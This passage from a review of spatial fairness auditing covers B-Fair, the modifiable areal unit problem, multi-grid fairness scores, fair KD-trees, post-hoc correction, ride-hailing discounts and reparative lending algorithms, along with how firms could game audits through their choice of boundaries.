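summed over linked pairs. Δᵢⱼ is 1 if the system rejects the person in the area with the higher share of the protected group and approves the other, and 0 otherwise. The calculation repeats for 1,000 plausible versions of the map. The audit then uses a low value from the resulting range, the 51st smallest, so that a very uncertain estimate is less likely to lead to a flag.

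Even a fair lender scores above zero. Suppose a lender approves 55% of applicants in both West and East, and half of all comparable pairs have one person from each district. Group B's share differs by 80 percentage points between the two people's areas. The chance that the lender rejects the person in East and approves the one in West is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25%, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10. In a city where comparable people's areas differ by 20 points on average, an equally fair lender would have an expected score of 0.05. A regulator who set a national limit of 0.07 would fail the first lender and pass the second.

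The lender that approves 70% in West and 40% in East scores 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.17, well above 0.10, but whether the audit flags it depends on step 2. If the regulator accepts citywide trends as legitimate, the surface can reproduce most of the difference between West and East. The fair-world model then also produces scores close to 0.17, and the lender passes.

B-Fair cannot detect discrimination between neighbours. In the city with districts North and South, every area is half group A and half group B, so |cᵢ − cⱼ| is zero for every pair of areas. The score is therefore zero, even though the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points within each district.

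### Results in simulated cities

The protocol's designers tested it on simulated cities, where they knew which systems were fair. Each city had 800 residents. On average, 35% of them belonged to the protected group, which clustered in some areas. In the cities with legitimate clustering, outcomes also formed regional clusters about as large as the group's, for unrelated reasons. In the unfair cities, a person in an area with a larger share of the protected group was more likely to be rejected. For example, someone with a 50% chance of rejection in an area where the share was 15% would have had a 62% chance in an area where it was 55%.

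In one set of tests, the auditor knew the group's true map and everyone's true merit, and only the assumption about regional variation changed. Every city in the next table had legitimate clustering.

| Regional variation allowed in a fair system | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Surface with r = 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| Surface with r = 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% |
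| Surface with r = 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Surface with r = 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Surface with r = 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% |
| Exactly the true amount | 5.3% | 73.4% |

Raising r from 3 to 5 eliminates two-thirds of the detections. The designers had fixed a rule for choosing r in advance, but it did not select any value. They used r = 3 for the rest of the study because it was the smallest r with an acceptable false-alarm rate in simulated cities they knew to be fair, but a regulator has no such cities to use in choosing r.

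They then compared local calibration, which is step 5 of the protocol, with a borrowed threshold. The borrowed threshold was the score that only 5% of fair cities without regional clusters exceeded, and they applied it to cities with clusters.

| What the auditor knows | Fair cities flagged: borrowed threshold | Fair cities flagged: local calibration | Unfair cities flagged: borrowed threshold | Unfair cities flagged: local calibration |
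|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true map and merit | 21.0% | 6.2% | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Only estimates of them | 9.2% | 3.4% | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold fails because legitimate clusters sometimes overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods by chance. This overlap barely changes the average score of fair cities, but it makes their scores vary much more from city to city. Larger samples do not remove this variation. With 1,600 residents per city instead of 800, the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities when the auditor knew the true map and merit.

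Two of the cities, which the designers picked as illustrations, show how a borrowed threshold can give the wrong result in an individual audit. City A is fair but scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441. The local audit clears it because its score is below 0.0508, a level that a fair system there would exceed about 5% of the time. City B is unfair but scored 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold. The local audit flags it because a fair system there would rarely exceed 0.0396.

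The case for local calibration is strong, but the audit remains weak. Real auditors have only estimated maps, and with these the audit misses 78% of unfair systems. Suppose half of all lenders discriminate to the degree in the simulations. A lender that the audit flags then has an 87% chance of being unfair, but one that passes still has a 45% chance, compared with 50% before the audit. If only one lender in ten discriminates, 58% of the flags are wrong. The audit's designers recommend treating a pass as weak evidence of fairness.

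Part of the loss comes from estimating the group's map from 800 people, which blurs the contrast between areas. A lender with more applicants would have a sharper map, but a larger sample also makes it easier to detect where the declared surface differs from real regional variation. With r = 3 and the true map and merit, the audit flagged 5.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 6.8% with 800 and 10.2% with 1,600. A surface that is fine enough for a small audit can therefore be too coarse for a large one, and the designers ask auditors to also report the verdicts from a coarser and a finer surface.

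### The data behind B-Fair

In this work, only the B-Fair paper uses data on real decisions. In the abstract and introduction, Jafta and colleagues describe their data as ProPublica's recidivism dataset, which would mean COMPAS, but their analysis uses the Chicago car-insurance quotes that ProPublica and Consumer Reports collected. The results, including a premium gap in dollars, are therefore about insurance, and the paper reports no test of B-Fair on recidivism scores.

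The insurance data are a poor fit for B-Fair. The method is meant to compare individuals without relying on zones, but each record is one insurer's quote for one hypothetical driver in one ZIP code, and the only comparison feature is the state's estimate of risk in that ZIP code. Jafta and colleagues report a correlation of 1 for this feature after removing its spatial component, which they regard as expected. If they mean the correlation between the original and adjusted feature, the adjustment subtracted the same amount everywhere and removed no spatial pattern.

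Their threshold also comes from shuffling, which breaks up the clusters on the map. The protocol's designers later found that using a fair world without clusters as the baseline produces too many false alarms, and premiums in Chicago are strongly clustered. The estimated $59 premium gap is uncertain and falls to about $32 with the best single estimate of the city's racial map. The analysis is consistent with ProPublica's findings but adds little support to them. No one has yet published a six-step audit of a real lender or insurer.

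### Income compared with the neighbourhood

The protocol's first declaration, that advantages linked to location do not count as merit, is its most contestable part. Suppose average incomes are $70,000 in West and $50,000 in East, and a lender approves everyone who earns at least $65,000. An applicant with $70,000 in West and one with $50,000 in East both have a remainder of zero, so B-Fair treats them as identical. The lender approves the first and rejects the second, and B-Fair counts the pair against the lender with full weight, although the lender applied the same income rule to both.

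Suppose another lender receives applications from two people who each earn $60,000, one in West and one in East, and rejects only the one in East. B-Fair gives this pair a low weight or does not link them at all, because their remainders are −$10,000 and +$10,000. Yet many people would call the rejection the clearest case of discrimination by neighbourhood.

A reasonable argument for the adjustment is that incomes in East may be low because of past discrimination in schooling, jobs and lending, so comparing raw incomes would let the lender pass that disadvantage on. But people's ability to repay a loan depends on how much they earn, not on how their income compares with their neighbours'. The adjustment makes more sense for something like a credit score that a lender has lowered because of the applicant's neighbourhood, which is the designers' example of an illegitimate use of location. The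 designers accept that flood insurance should depend on location, and a regulator would have to make that exception in step 1.

The simulations cannot show whether it is right to remove the location component from merit, because the designers built the simulated cities so that, in a fair one, decisions depend on merit with that component removed. The designers acknowledge that they did not examine systems in which legitimate merit varies by place, as income does for a lender.

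The first two steps also conflict. Step 1 rules out regional differences in income as a reason for regional differences in approval, but step 2 allows smooth regional differences in approval whatever their cause. A lender that applies one income limit to everyone would pass if rich and poor areas were far apart, because the smooth surface could follow the difference, and might fail if they were a few streets apart. The audit's verdict would depend on the size of the neighbourhoods rather than on how the lender treated applicants. Auditors could expose this by running the audit with both raw and adjusted incomes and reporting both verdicts, which the protocol does not currently require.

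## How the choice of boundaries changes the verdict

Even an audit much simpler than the six-step protocol, such as a comparison of approval rates between zones, can give a different result when the zones are redrawn. This is the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP), which takes two forms. The scale effect is a change in the result when zones become larger or smaller, for example when an auditor replaces census tracts with counties. The zoning effect is a change in the result when zones stay the same size but their borders move.

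### Four blocks on four maps

In a hypothetical city of four blocks arranged in a square, each with 100 applicants, a lender approves 80% of applicants in the two western blocks and 40% in the two eastern ones.

| Map | Applicants per zone | Approval rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate blocks | 100 | 80%, 80%, 40%, 40% | 40 points |
| West half and east half | 200 | 80%, 40% | 40 points |
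| North half and south half | 200 | 60%, 60% | 0 points |
| Whole city | 400 | 60% | Nothing to compare |

The lender makes the same 240 loans in every row. The second and third maps have zones of equal size but lead to opposite verdicts, which is the zoning effect. The last map removes the gap by making the zone larger, which is the scale effect. A fair lender would almost never produce the 40-point gap between west and east by chance, with 200 people in each group.

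Suppose a regulator forbids any two zones to differ by more than 10 points but lets the lender choose the zones. The lender can try each map on its own decisions and submit the one that divides north from south. Every number in its report would be correct, and it might have a business reason for the map, such as one branch for the north and another for the south. It could also limit the audit to the western half, where the figure is 80% in both blocks. Choosing boundaries this way resembles gerrymandering, in which political parties draw electoral districts to their advantage.

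A critic can also make a fair lender look biased by trying enough maps. If the lender approves 240 of 400 applicants, about one in twenty arbitrary divisions into two equal halves will show a gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points or more by chance.

### Scoring a model on many maps

Xie and colleagues proposed to judge a model on many maps instead of one. In their scheme, an auditor lays a series of grids over the area, with different numbers of rows and columns, and measures on each grid how much the model's performance varies between zones. The score is the average over all the grids:

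score = Σ Pr(P) × [average of d(M(p), E(P)) over the zones p of map P], summed over the maps P.

Here Pr(P) is the weight of map P, M(p) is the model's performance in zone p, E(P) is a target level of performance and d is a distance, either squared or absolute. With squared distance and the average as the target, the quantity in brackets is the variance between zones. A lower score means a fairer model.

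In the four-block city, the variance is 0.04 on the map of west and east, because both rates are 0.2 away from the average of 0.6. It is also 0.04 on the map of four blocks, but zero on the map of north and south. The average variance across the three maps is 0.027, so the lender can't appear fair by choosing one favourable map.

But somebody still has to choose the maps and their weights. Suppose the lender adds one map with three horizontal strips and another with four. If applicants are spread evenly within the blocks, every strip has a 60% approval rate, so both new maps score zero and the average falls to 0.016. Xie and colleagues give every grid equal weight by default but let users choose other weights, so the lender could dilute the score while appearing thorough.

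### Training on a randomly drawn map

The same paper also describes how to train a model that performs evenly across many maps. Training starts without regard to fairness and continues that way until the model's performance settles. That first model's average performance becomes the target E(P), so that a later model cannot score well by being equally bad everywhere.

Before each pass through the training data, the second stage draws one grid at random (early on, it keeps each grid for several passes) and measures the model's performance in every zone. It then sets a learning rate for each zone, which controls how strongly the examples from that zone change the model. The rate is zero for zones that meet the target and rises the further a zone falls below it. If three zones fall short by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the published formula gives the first the full rate, the second 37.5% of it and the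 third none, because it measures every shortfall from the smallest one. For the same reason, the formula is undefined when only one zone falls short.

Xie and colleagues tested this on satellite images of about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley, taken in August 2018. The model had to identify the crop or land cover at each point from ten bands of reflected light. They used all 24 grids with up to five rows and five columns, excluding the single-zone map. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it names a crop with how much of that crop it finds. A perfect score is 1.

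The experiments use absolute distance rather than variance. For each of the 24 grids, they average the distances between the zones' F1 scores and the grid's average F1 score. The last column is the sum of these 24 averages.

| Training method | Overall F1 score | Unevenness across the 24 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.572 | 1.379 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for unfairness | 0.566 | 1.319 |
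| Fairness on one grid only (four columns) | 0.576 | 1.356 |
| Fairness on one grid only (four rows) | 0.542 | 1.355 |
| Fairness on randomly drawn grids | 0.573 | 1.094 |

Random grids reduced the unevenness by 21% with no loss of overall accuracy, and by 39% with an unweighted F1 score. Training on a single grid made the model's performance more even on that grid but helped little on the others, as one would expect if fairness depends on the map. Averaging over all 24 grids at every step took 9.5 hours instead of 2.5 and did no better.

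This is good evidence that developers can spread errors more evenly over land without losing accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about decisions on people. A wrong crop label can affect a farmer's subsidy or insurance, but the experiment involved no applicants and no protected groups. The method also needs correct labels in every zone, and a lender does not have these for the applicants it rejected. The researchers trained and tested on the same 24 rectangular grids, so they did not show that the model's errors would also be evenly spread across zones of other shapes.

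### Nearly empty zones

Satellite data suit this score because they cover the ground evenly. Even on the finest of the 24 grids, each zone had about 400,000 test points. People are spread much less evenly, and Sacharidis and colleagues showed that when data are uneven, the score can rank a fair system below an unfair one.

One test used two datasets of 10,000 decisions each. In the first, the locations came from mortgage applications in Florida and a coin toss decided each case, so the decisions were fair by design. In the second, the locations were spread evenly over a rectangle, and approval was twice as common in the left half as in the right. Both datasets were scored on 100 random grids, each with roughly 10 to 40 rows and 10 to 40 columns. The fair dataset scored 0.0522 and the unfair one 0.0431, so the unfair decisions looked fairer.

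The cause is random noise in small zones. If a zone has n people and a true approval rate of q, chance alone gives its observed rate a variance of q(1 − q)/n. In the unfair dataset, the real difference between two-thirds and one-third contributes about 0.028. A typical 25 by 25 grid puts 16 people in each zone, and noise at that size adds about 0.014. The total is 0.042, close to the reported score. The fair dataset has no real difference, so all of its 0.0522 is noise, as much as zones of about five people would produce. The noise is this high because Florida's applicants cluster in cities, leaving many zones almost empty.

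The same problem appears when an auditor uses the score to find suspicious places. On a grid of the Bank of America mortgages, the 50 zones that contributed most were all sparse and contained only rejections. The largest was a zone in Iowa with five applicants. At the bank's overall approval rate, five applicants in a row would all be rejected about once in 126 tries, which is unremarkable on a grid with 5,000 cells. The log-likelihood ratio for this zone is about 4.8, half of what the scan required. (The paper gives 0.96, which is the value for a single rejection.)

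An auditor could correct the score by subtracting the variance expected from chance alone. That would leave roughly zero for the Florida data and 0.028 for the rectangle, which ranks them correctly. But the auditor would still have to choose the maps and would need enough people in each zone to estimate the remaining variance reliably.

### Models steered to look fair

A developer can also keep the auditor's map and change the model to suit it. Many models have the same overall accuracy but make their errors in different places. *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that the accuracy of a cotton-mapping model varied widely between 10-kilometre squares, and notes that the pattern can change when developers retrain the model.

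A lender in the four-block city could exploit this freedom if it knew that the auditor compares only halves of the city. It would approve 80% of applicants in the north-western and south-eastern blocks and 40% in the other two. It still makes 240 loans, and every half has a 60% approval rate, whether the line runs north to south or east to west. But each block's approval rate differs by 40 percentage points from the rates in the blocks beside it.

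To produce this kind of result on purpose, the researchers chose one map on which the model should look fair and another on which it should look unfair. They worked out whether accuracy in each zone had to rise or fall to meet each aim, and trained only on zones where both aims required the same change. Whenever the overall F1 score drifted too far from the original model's, they ran an ordinary training pass to bring it back.

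In an experiment on the California crops, researchers tried to inject bias into a grid of four rows and four columns while protecting between one and four other grids. The protected grids were about as fair as under honest fairness training, the target grid was less fair, and the overall F1 score barely changed. However, when there were more grids to protect, the target grid was sometimes fairer than under ordinary training. Much of the hidden bias therefore came from improving that grid less than the others.

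The researchers could more easily make the model perform badly in a single zone, by leaving that zone's examples out of the training data or changing their labels. In a test on Indonesian palm oil plantations, relabelling one zone made the model classify much of the plantation there as forest. The overall F1 score stayed at a similar level, so the error would not be apparent from it.

These experiments also concern land rather than people, and all the grids were rectangular. But the same arithmetic applies to lending, where a firm controls the decisions directly. The practical lesson from He and colleagues is that checking more maps makes bias harder to hide. Hiding it is easier for a firm that knows exactly which maps will be checked.

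### House prices in Paris

The scale of an audit can matter even without manipulation. In *Geospatial Disparities*, Fernandes Machado, Hu and colleagues compared a property website's price estimates with the actual prices of about 11,500 homes sold in Paris in 2019. The average difference was €203 per square metre, about 2% of the median price, when errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and €1,179, or 11%, when they did not.

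The researchers sorted prices into five classes and calculated two measures. The first is a version of equalised odds. For flats whose true price is in a given class, it compares how often the model predicts each class in one area and in the whole city, and reports the largest difference over all 25 combinations of true and predicted class. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between the model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are right. The website supplied only prices, so they derived confidence from how close each estimate was to the middle of a class.

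The city has 20 districts, called arrondissements. The table shows some of them.

| Area | Unfairness (equalised odds) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All of Paris | 0 by definition | 0.028 |
| 1st arrondissement | 0.301 | 0.188 |
| 6th | 0.637 | 0.126 |
| 7th | 0.625 | 0.170 |
| 14th | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 18th | 0.145 | 0.029 |

Every one of the 20 arrondissements has a higher calibration error than the city as a whole. The researchers also started from two small areas, at the Champ de Mars and in Montmartre, and added rings of neighbouring areas. Both measures fell towards zero as the region grew. A website that reported only citywide figures would therefore mislead a seller near the Champ de Mars about how reliable its estimate is.

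Some of this pattern is built into the measures. The first compares an area with the city, so it has to reach zero once the area is the whole city. Small samples also inflate both measures. An average arrondissement has about 575 sales. With those sales divided into ten groups by confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of about 0.05 by chance, compared with about 0.01 for all of Paris. The equalised-odds measure takes the largest of 25 differences, so one or two cheap flats in an expensive district can determine it. The study provides convincing evidence that citywide figures hide local errors, but its evidence for how large those errors are in any particular arrondissement is less convincing.

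### Scanning many regions

The scan for unusual regions uses the highest log-likelihood ratio among the regions on its list, so a lender can't dilute the evidence by adding favourable maps, as it could with an average. In the four-block city, the western half has a ratio of 34.5 and the northern half has a ratio of zero. Adding the northern half to the list leaves the highest ratio at 34.5.

The threshold for significance rises slowly as regions are added. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, it is about 8.2 with 1,000 unrelated regions and 12.6 with 100,000. The ratio for a given gap grows in proportion to the number of applicants, so an auditor who searches 100 times as many regions needs only about 50% more applicants to detect the same gap.

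The scan is therefore much harder to manipulate than the average, but its verdict still depends on the choice of boundaries. Sacharidis and colleagues search a list of regions that the auditor fixes in advance, and if that list contained only the northern and southern halves, the lender would pass. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* says it is unclear how robust the scan is to boundary changes, and objects that it lacks principled guidance on region sizes.

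The shape of the regions tested also affects the verdict. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants across a large map but only 20% of the 100 applicants in a narrow strip beside a railway. A region drawn exactly around the strip would have a log-likelihood ratio of about 33. If the smallest square on the list that contains the strip also includes 300 neighbours with the normal approval rate, the square's approval rate is 50% and its ratio is 8.2, which is below the threshold of 9.6 in the Bank of America audit.

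The choice of the map's outer border also matters, because the scan compares a region with everything else on the map. If the Bank of America audit had covered only California, the scan would have compared the northern California cell with the rest of the state, and the result might have been different.

### Replacing zones with a smooth surface

Jafta and colleagues use a smooth surface instead of zones. It has no internal borders to move, so the zoning effect largely disappears. The scale effect remains, because someone has to decide how quickly the surface may change from place to place.

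In the simulated cities of *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, surfaces with a finer grid of points (a larger r) detected fewer unfair cities but also raised fewer false alarms. After each version was adjusted to a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, the audit still detected 48% of unfair cities with r = 3 and only 25% with r = 6. The coarsest surface, r = 2, detected 46%.

The same value of r also gives different distances in study areas of different sizes. With r = 3, the points are 5 kilometres apart in a city 10 kilometres across, but 50 kilometres apart in a region 100 kilometres across. A lender could make the permitted differences coarser or finer just by changing the study area. The protocol's designers therefore want regulators to state the scale as a distance.

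Zones can also come from the data. A surface fitted to records that give location only by census tract or ZIP code, such as the Bank of America mortgages and the Chicago insurance quotes, still depends on where the Census Bureau or the Postal Service drew the borders.

### What an audit should report about its zones

No method removes the need to choose boundaries, so an auditor should fix the scale of the zones in advance and also report the verdicts at neighbouring scales, as *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* does for its smooth surface.

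| What to report | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The study area and the reason for its outer border | Leaving out places that would reveal a gap |
| The size of the zones, in kilometres and in applicants | Mistaking noise in small zones for unfairness |
| Who chose the zones, and when | Trying maps until one gives the desired verdict |
| The result on every map, including the worst | Averaging a gap away |
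| The number of regions searched and the threshold used | False alarms from a long search |
| The smallest gap the audit could have detected in a typical zone | Mistaking a lack of data for fairness |

*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* offers a workable rule for choosing cell sizes. The largest cell should contain no more than half the population, and the smallest should match the smallest unit that matters in the area, such as a city block. The auditor then adds sizes in between and shifts each grid several times, so that borders do not cut through the same affected neighbourhood on every map.

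The list should also include the firm's own zones, such as an insurer's rating territories or a retailer's delivery areas, because the firm's treatment of customers changes at those borders. An auditor who used only census tracts could blur a sharp change at the edge of a territory.

Different maps will sometimes give different verdicts, and counting how many clear the firm is a poor way to settle the matter. In the four-block city, the 40-point gap between west and east is still there when the city is divided into north and south, but the averages hide it. A gap too large to be chance, after allowing for the search across maps, needs an explanation even if other maps don't show it. If a gap appears on only one map, in a zone with few applicants, the auditor should collect more data before accusing anyone.

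## Whether correcting a model helps the people it disadvantages

Finding a gap between neighbourhoods does not help the residents until somebody corrects the model, and even a correction can make the map look fairer without improving their chances. Saxena and colleagues complain that researchers justify spatial methods by the link between location and race or income, then rarely check whether gaps by race or income shrink. One of the two papers they name, Shaham and colleagues' work on smooth scoring curves, measured how evenly the curves treated taxi trips and grid cells but did not compare racial or income groups. The criticism fits that paper well. It fits the other, an audit by Sacharidis and colleagues, less well, because an audit changes no decisions and so has no effect on those gaps to measure.

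### Redrawing zones to reduce calibration error

Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2024), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, correct a model by redrawing the zones it uses as its location feature. Their aim is for the model's scores to match actual outcomes in every zone. They measure any mismatch with the expected neighbourhood calibration error (ENCE):

ENCE = Σ (|Nᵢ| / |D|) × |o(Nᵢ) − e(Nᵢ)|, summed over the zones Nᵢ.

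Here |Nᵢ| is the number of people in the zone, |D| is the number on the whole map, o(Nᵢ) is the share of the zone's people with a favourable outcome, and e(Nᵢ) is their average score. If 70% of applicants in both West and East would repay, but the average score is 70% in West and 50% in East, the ENCE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The method adapts the KD-tree, a standard way for databases to divide up a map. A KD-tree cuts the map in two, cuts each half in two in the other direction, and continues for a chosen number of rounds. Ten rounds give up to 1,024 zones. An ordinary KD-tree usually cuts at the median, so that both sides have the same number of records. The fair KD-tree chooses its cuts differently:

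1. The developer lays a fine grid over the map, trains a model and records each person's score.
2. For every possible cut along a grid line, the algorithm compares the number of favourable outcomes that the scores predict on each side with the actual number. It picks the cut for which the two errors are closest in size.
3. It repeats step 2 inside each new zone until it has completed the chosen number of rounds.
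4. The developer replaces everyone's old location with their new zone and trains the model again.

An iterative version retrains the model after every round. With ten rounds it took 189 seconds, compared with 102 for the basic version.

Step 2 can't distinguish between cuts when the errors cancel over the whole area. Suppose a street has four blocks with 100 applicants each, and the model predicts 10 repayments too many in the first and third blocks and 10 too few in the second and fourth. The net errors on the two sides of any cut are then equal in size. But a cut after the first block gives an ENCE of 0.05, while a cut in the middle gives zero, even though the average score in every block is 10 percentage points off. Shaham and colleagues proved more generally that, for a given model, dividing zones further can never lower ENCE, because smaller zones leave less room for errors to cancel.

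Retraining in step 4 may bring real improvements, so the method has to be judged by its results. Shaham and colleagues tested it on 1,153 records from Los Angeles and 966 from Houston, each of which appears to describe a high school. The model predicted whether the school's average score on the ACT, a US college admissions test, reached 22. Its inputs were local unemployment, income, education and marriage rates, the share of students with reduced-price lunches, and the neighbourhood.

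Before any correction, the Los Angeles model was often badly calibrated in the most populous ZIP codes, even though its average score across the test data was within about 3% of the true rate. Both versions of the fair KD-tree had lower ENCE than a standard reweighting method, training on randomly drawn grids, and ordinary KD-trees. This held for three kinds of model in both cities, with similar accuracy.

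The advantage grew with the number of zones, but the results for the finest maps are unconvincing. Ten rounds divide 1,153 schools among up to 1,024 zones, or about one school per zone, so ENCE mostly measures the model's error on individual schools. Four rounds produce 16 zones of about 72 schools each, which is a more meaningful test.

The complaint about missing proof of benefit applies to Shaham and colleagues, who want to protect people from underprivileged groups but report only calibration and accuracy. Their data include median income and reduced-price lunches, so they could have checked whether the model's errors for poor schools shrank relative to those for rich ones. Their predictions also aren't used to make any decision, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any student would gain.

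### Adjusting a finished model

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its output. *PROMIS* (2025), by Dimitris Kyriakopoulos, Dimitris Sacharidis and colleagues, describes a way to do this without the original training data. The developer limits how much the performance of the corrected predictions may differ from the original model's. Within that limit, an optimiser searches for adjustments that minimise a measure of spatial unfairness. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and its designers describe it as robust to gerrymandering.

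The paper's abstract reports that the method reduced spatial bias on real datasets with minimal loss of performance and outperformed other ways of adjusting a finished model. It describes spatial bias as often tied to "sensitive socioeconomic factors", but it reports no reductions in gaps by race or income.

The limit on lost performance can affect who benefits. Suppose the lender in West and East may change only 100 of its decisions. An optimiser could approve 50 more people in East and 50 fewer in West, which would cut the gap between the districts from 30 points to 20. To lose as little accuracy as possible, it would change the decisions closest to the cut-off score.

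If group A's applicants have higher credit scores, all 50 new approvals in East might go to group A, and all 50 new rejections in West might fall on group B. Group A's approvals would rise from 670 to 720 and group B's would fall from 430 to 380, widening the racial gap from 24 points to 34. This is an invented worst case, not a result from *PROMIS*, but it would be an improvement by any measure based only on place.

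### Equal districts, unequal neighbours

Equal approval rates across districts don't guarantee fair treatment within them. Suppose the lender moves 150 loans from West to East, so that it approves 55% of applicants in both. The effect on each group depends on who gets the new loans. In the third row of the table, the new rejections in West fall evenly on both groups, but 40 of the 150 new loans in East go to group A. The lender then approves 80 of group A's 100 applicants in East and 470 of group B's 900.

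The last two rows show a lender that already approves group A 20 points more often than group B in each district. Its correction lowers everyone's chances of approval by 15 points in West and raises them by 15 points in East.

| Lender | Gap between districts | Racial gap citywide | Racial gap within East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lender | 30 points | 24 points | 0 points |
| Corrected, with new loans shared evenly | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
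| Corrected, with new loans favouring group A | 0 points | 5 points | 28 points |
| Lender that also favours group A within districts | 30 points | 31 points | 20 points |
| The same lender, corrected | 0 points | 7 points | 20 points |

In the third row, the correction created a gap between neighbours in East, and in the last row it left an existing gap unchanged. An auditor who compared only the districts would still call all three corrections a complete success, and one who compared the races citywide would see a large improvement each time.

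A gap can also close without anyone gaining. If the lender lowers its approval rate in West to 40%, both the district gap and the racial gap disappear, but Group B gets 400 loans instead of 430.

### Cheaper rides in Chicago

Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi (2023), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making*, come closer to measuring a benefit for disadvantaged people. The price differences that researchers had found in Chicago may have ordinary explanations, but a city could still subsidise rides for residents who lack good public transport. Saxena and colleagues studied trips from January to October 2021, using a regional planning agency's list of economically disconnected areas, where about a third of the city's residents live. These areas have high concentrations of low-income households and of minority residents or people with limited English.

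To estimate how many more trips people would take at lower prices, Saxena and colleagues relied on how the app rounds its surge multiplier, which raises fares when demand is high. A rider at 1.449 sees 1.4 and a rider at 1.451 sees 1.5. Conditions are almost identical on either side of the threshold, so a drop in rides there should be due to the price. But the city's data do not include the multiplier, so they had to infer it from the fares.

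The table gives their estimates for trips that begin or end in a disconnected area.

| Pricing | Trips in ten months | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 5.07 million | |
| $5 off every such trip | 6.62 million | +31% |
| FairRide, a price model fitted only to these trips | 6.87 million | +36% |
| A fixed discount of 42% | 8.14 million | +61% |

The flat $5 discount produced 86% as many extra trips as FairRide. An existing price model, fitted to the same trip data, came within about 2,200 trips of FairRide's total. Most of the gain therefore comes from lower prices, and a city could get that part without a new algorithm.

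Saxena and colleagues also estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what riders are willing to pay and what they pay. They put the gain from the $5 discount at about $0.4 million. That can't be right, because the riders who already make these 5.07 million trips would save about $25 million. The estimated numbers of trips are more plausible, but they also depend on the inferred multipliers.

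By the standard of the later position paper, which Saxena also led, this study does well to define disadvantage by race and income and to compare results before and after the correction. But the data do not identify riders. A wealthy visitor to a restaurant in a disconnected area counts the same as a resident going to work, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would reach poor or non-white riders. The extra trips are also predictions, since no company or city tried the discounts.

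### The case that repairing a model treats a symptom

Even a correction that reached the right people might leave the cause of their disadvantage in place. Geographers who study spatial justice have long argued that governments and markets produce unequal places through decisions about housing, transport and investment. On this view, a lending model trained on the resulting data reflects an injustice that happened before anyone applied for a loan.

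Lohia and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Fairness* that fairness methods usually examine one decision and take applicants' finances as given. In US mortgage lending, those finances reflect a history in which the federal government refused to insure mortgages in neighbourhoods where Black people lived, which left Black families with less chance to build wealth through housing. In 2019 the median net wealth was $184,000 for white people and $23,000 for Black people. A family with little wealth has less money for a down payment, so a lender that ignores race and predicts repayment perfectly will still reject Black applicants more often.

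The argument against correcting a model is strongest when the model is accurate. Suppose that 70% of applicants in West and 40% in East would repay, because families in East have smaller savings to fall back on when they lose a job, and that the lender approves exactly these people. Equalizing approval rates by moving 150 loans from West to East then means lending to 150 people who will default, and who may lose their homes and damage their credit records. It also means refusing loans to 150 people in West who would have repaid.

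So and colleagues also tested how long the effects of redlining lasted. In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods from A to D by lending risk. The researchers used census data from 1940 to 2016 to compare D-graded neighbourhoods with similar, better-graded ones within 15 kilometres. Homes in the D-graded areas were worth less throughout. In the 1940s, buyers there could expect a ten-year return 16 to 20 percentage points lower. The gap in returns disappeared after the Fair Housing Act of 1968 but returned to about its earlier size after the foreclosure crisis of 2008.

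This is good evidence that disadvantage persisted, but weaker evidence that the grades caused it. The agency's maps recorded existing prejudice, and a different agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), ran the discriminatory insurance policy. So and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the grades as a sign of how officials and estate agents saw each neighbourhood. They also say that unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods could affect the results.

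### Algorithms that estimate reparations

So and colleagues propose reparative algorithms, which help to redress past harm instead of making today's decisions more even. As an example, they estimate how much money it would take to turn rejections of Black mortgage applicants into approvals.

They trained a model on the 2020 federal mortgage register to predict who gets a prime loan, meaning one with an interest rate close to the market's best. They left out race, as lenders must. For each Black applicant whom the model rejected, they then looked for a change that would reverse the decision, which could be a smaller loan relative to the house price or lower monthly debt payments relative to income. For example, someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 house has a loan-to-value ratio of 85%. If the model would accept 80%, reversing the decision costs $5,000.

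| | Conventional loans | FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants whom the model rejected | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Rejections that money could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total help with down payments | $891 million | None |
| Total help with debt payments | $3.6 million a month | $26 million a month |

FHA-insured loans require a down payment of only 3.5%, so a larger one did not reverse any rejections. For conventional loans, So and colleagues report that the average applicant needs $41,256 for the down payment and $205 a month towards debts. But their totals fit a different reading, in which about 21,600 people need help with the down payment and about 17,500 need help with debts.

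They used the same model to assess a real programme. Evanston, Illinois, offers $25,000 for housing to Black residents who lived in the city between 1919 and 1968 or whose ancestors did. In Cook County, which includes Evanston, $25,000 towards a down payment would have reversed 500 of 1,843 rejections for conventional loans, or 27%. For FHA-insured loans, spending the money on debt payments over two years would have reversed about two-thirds of rejections.

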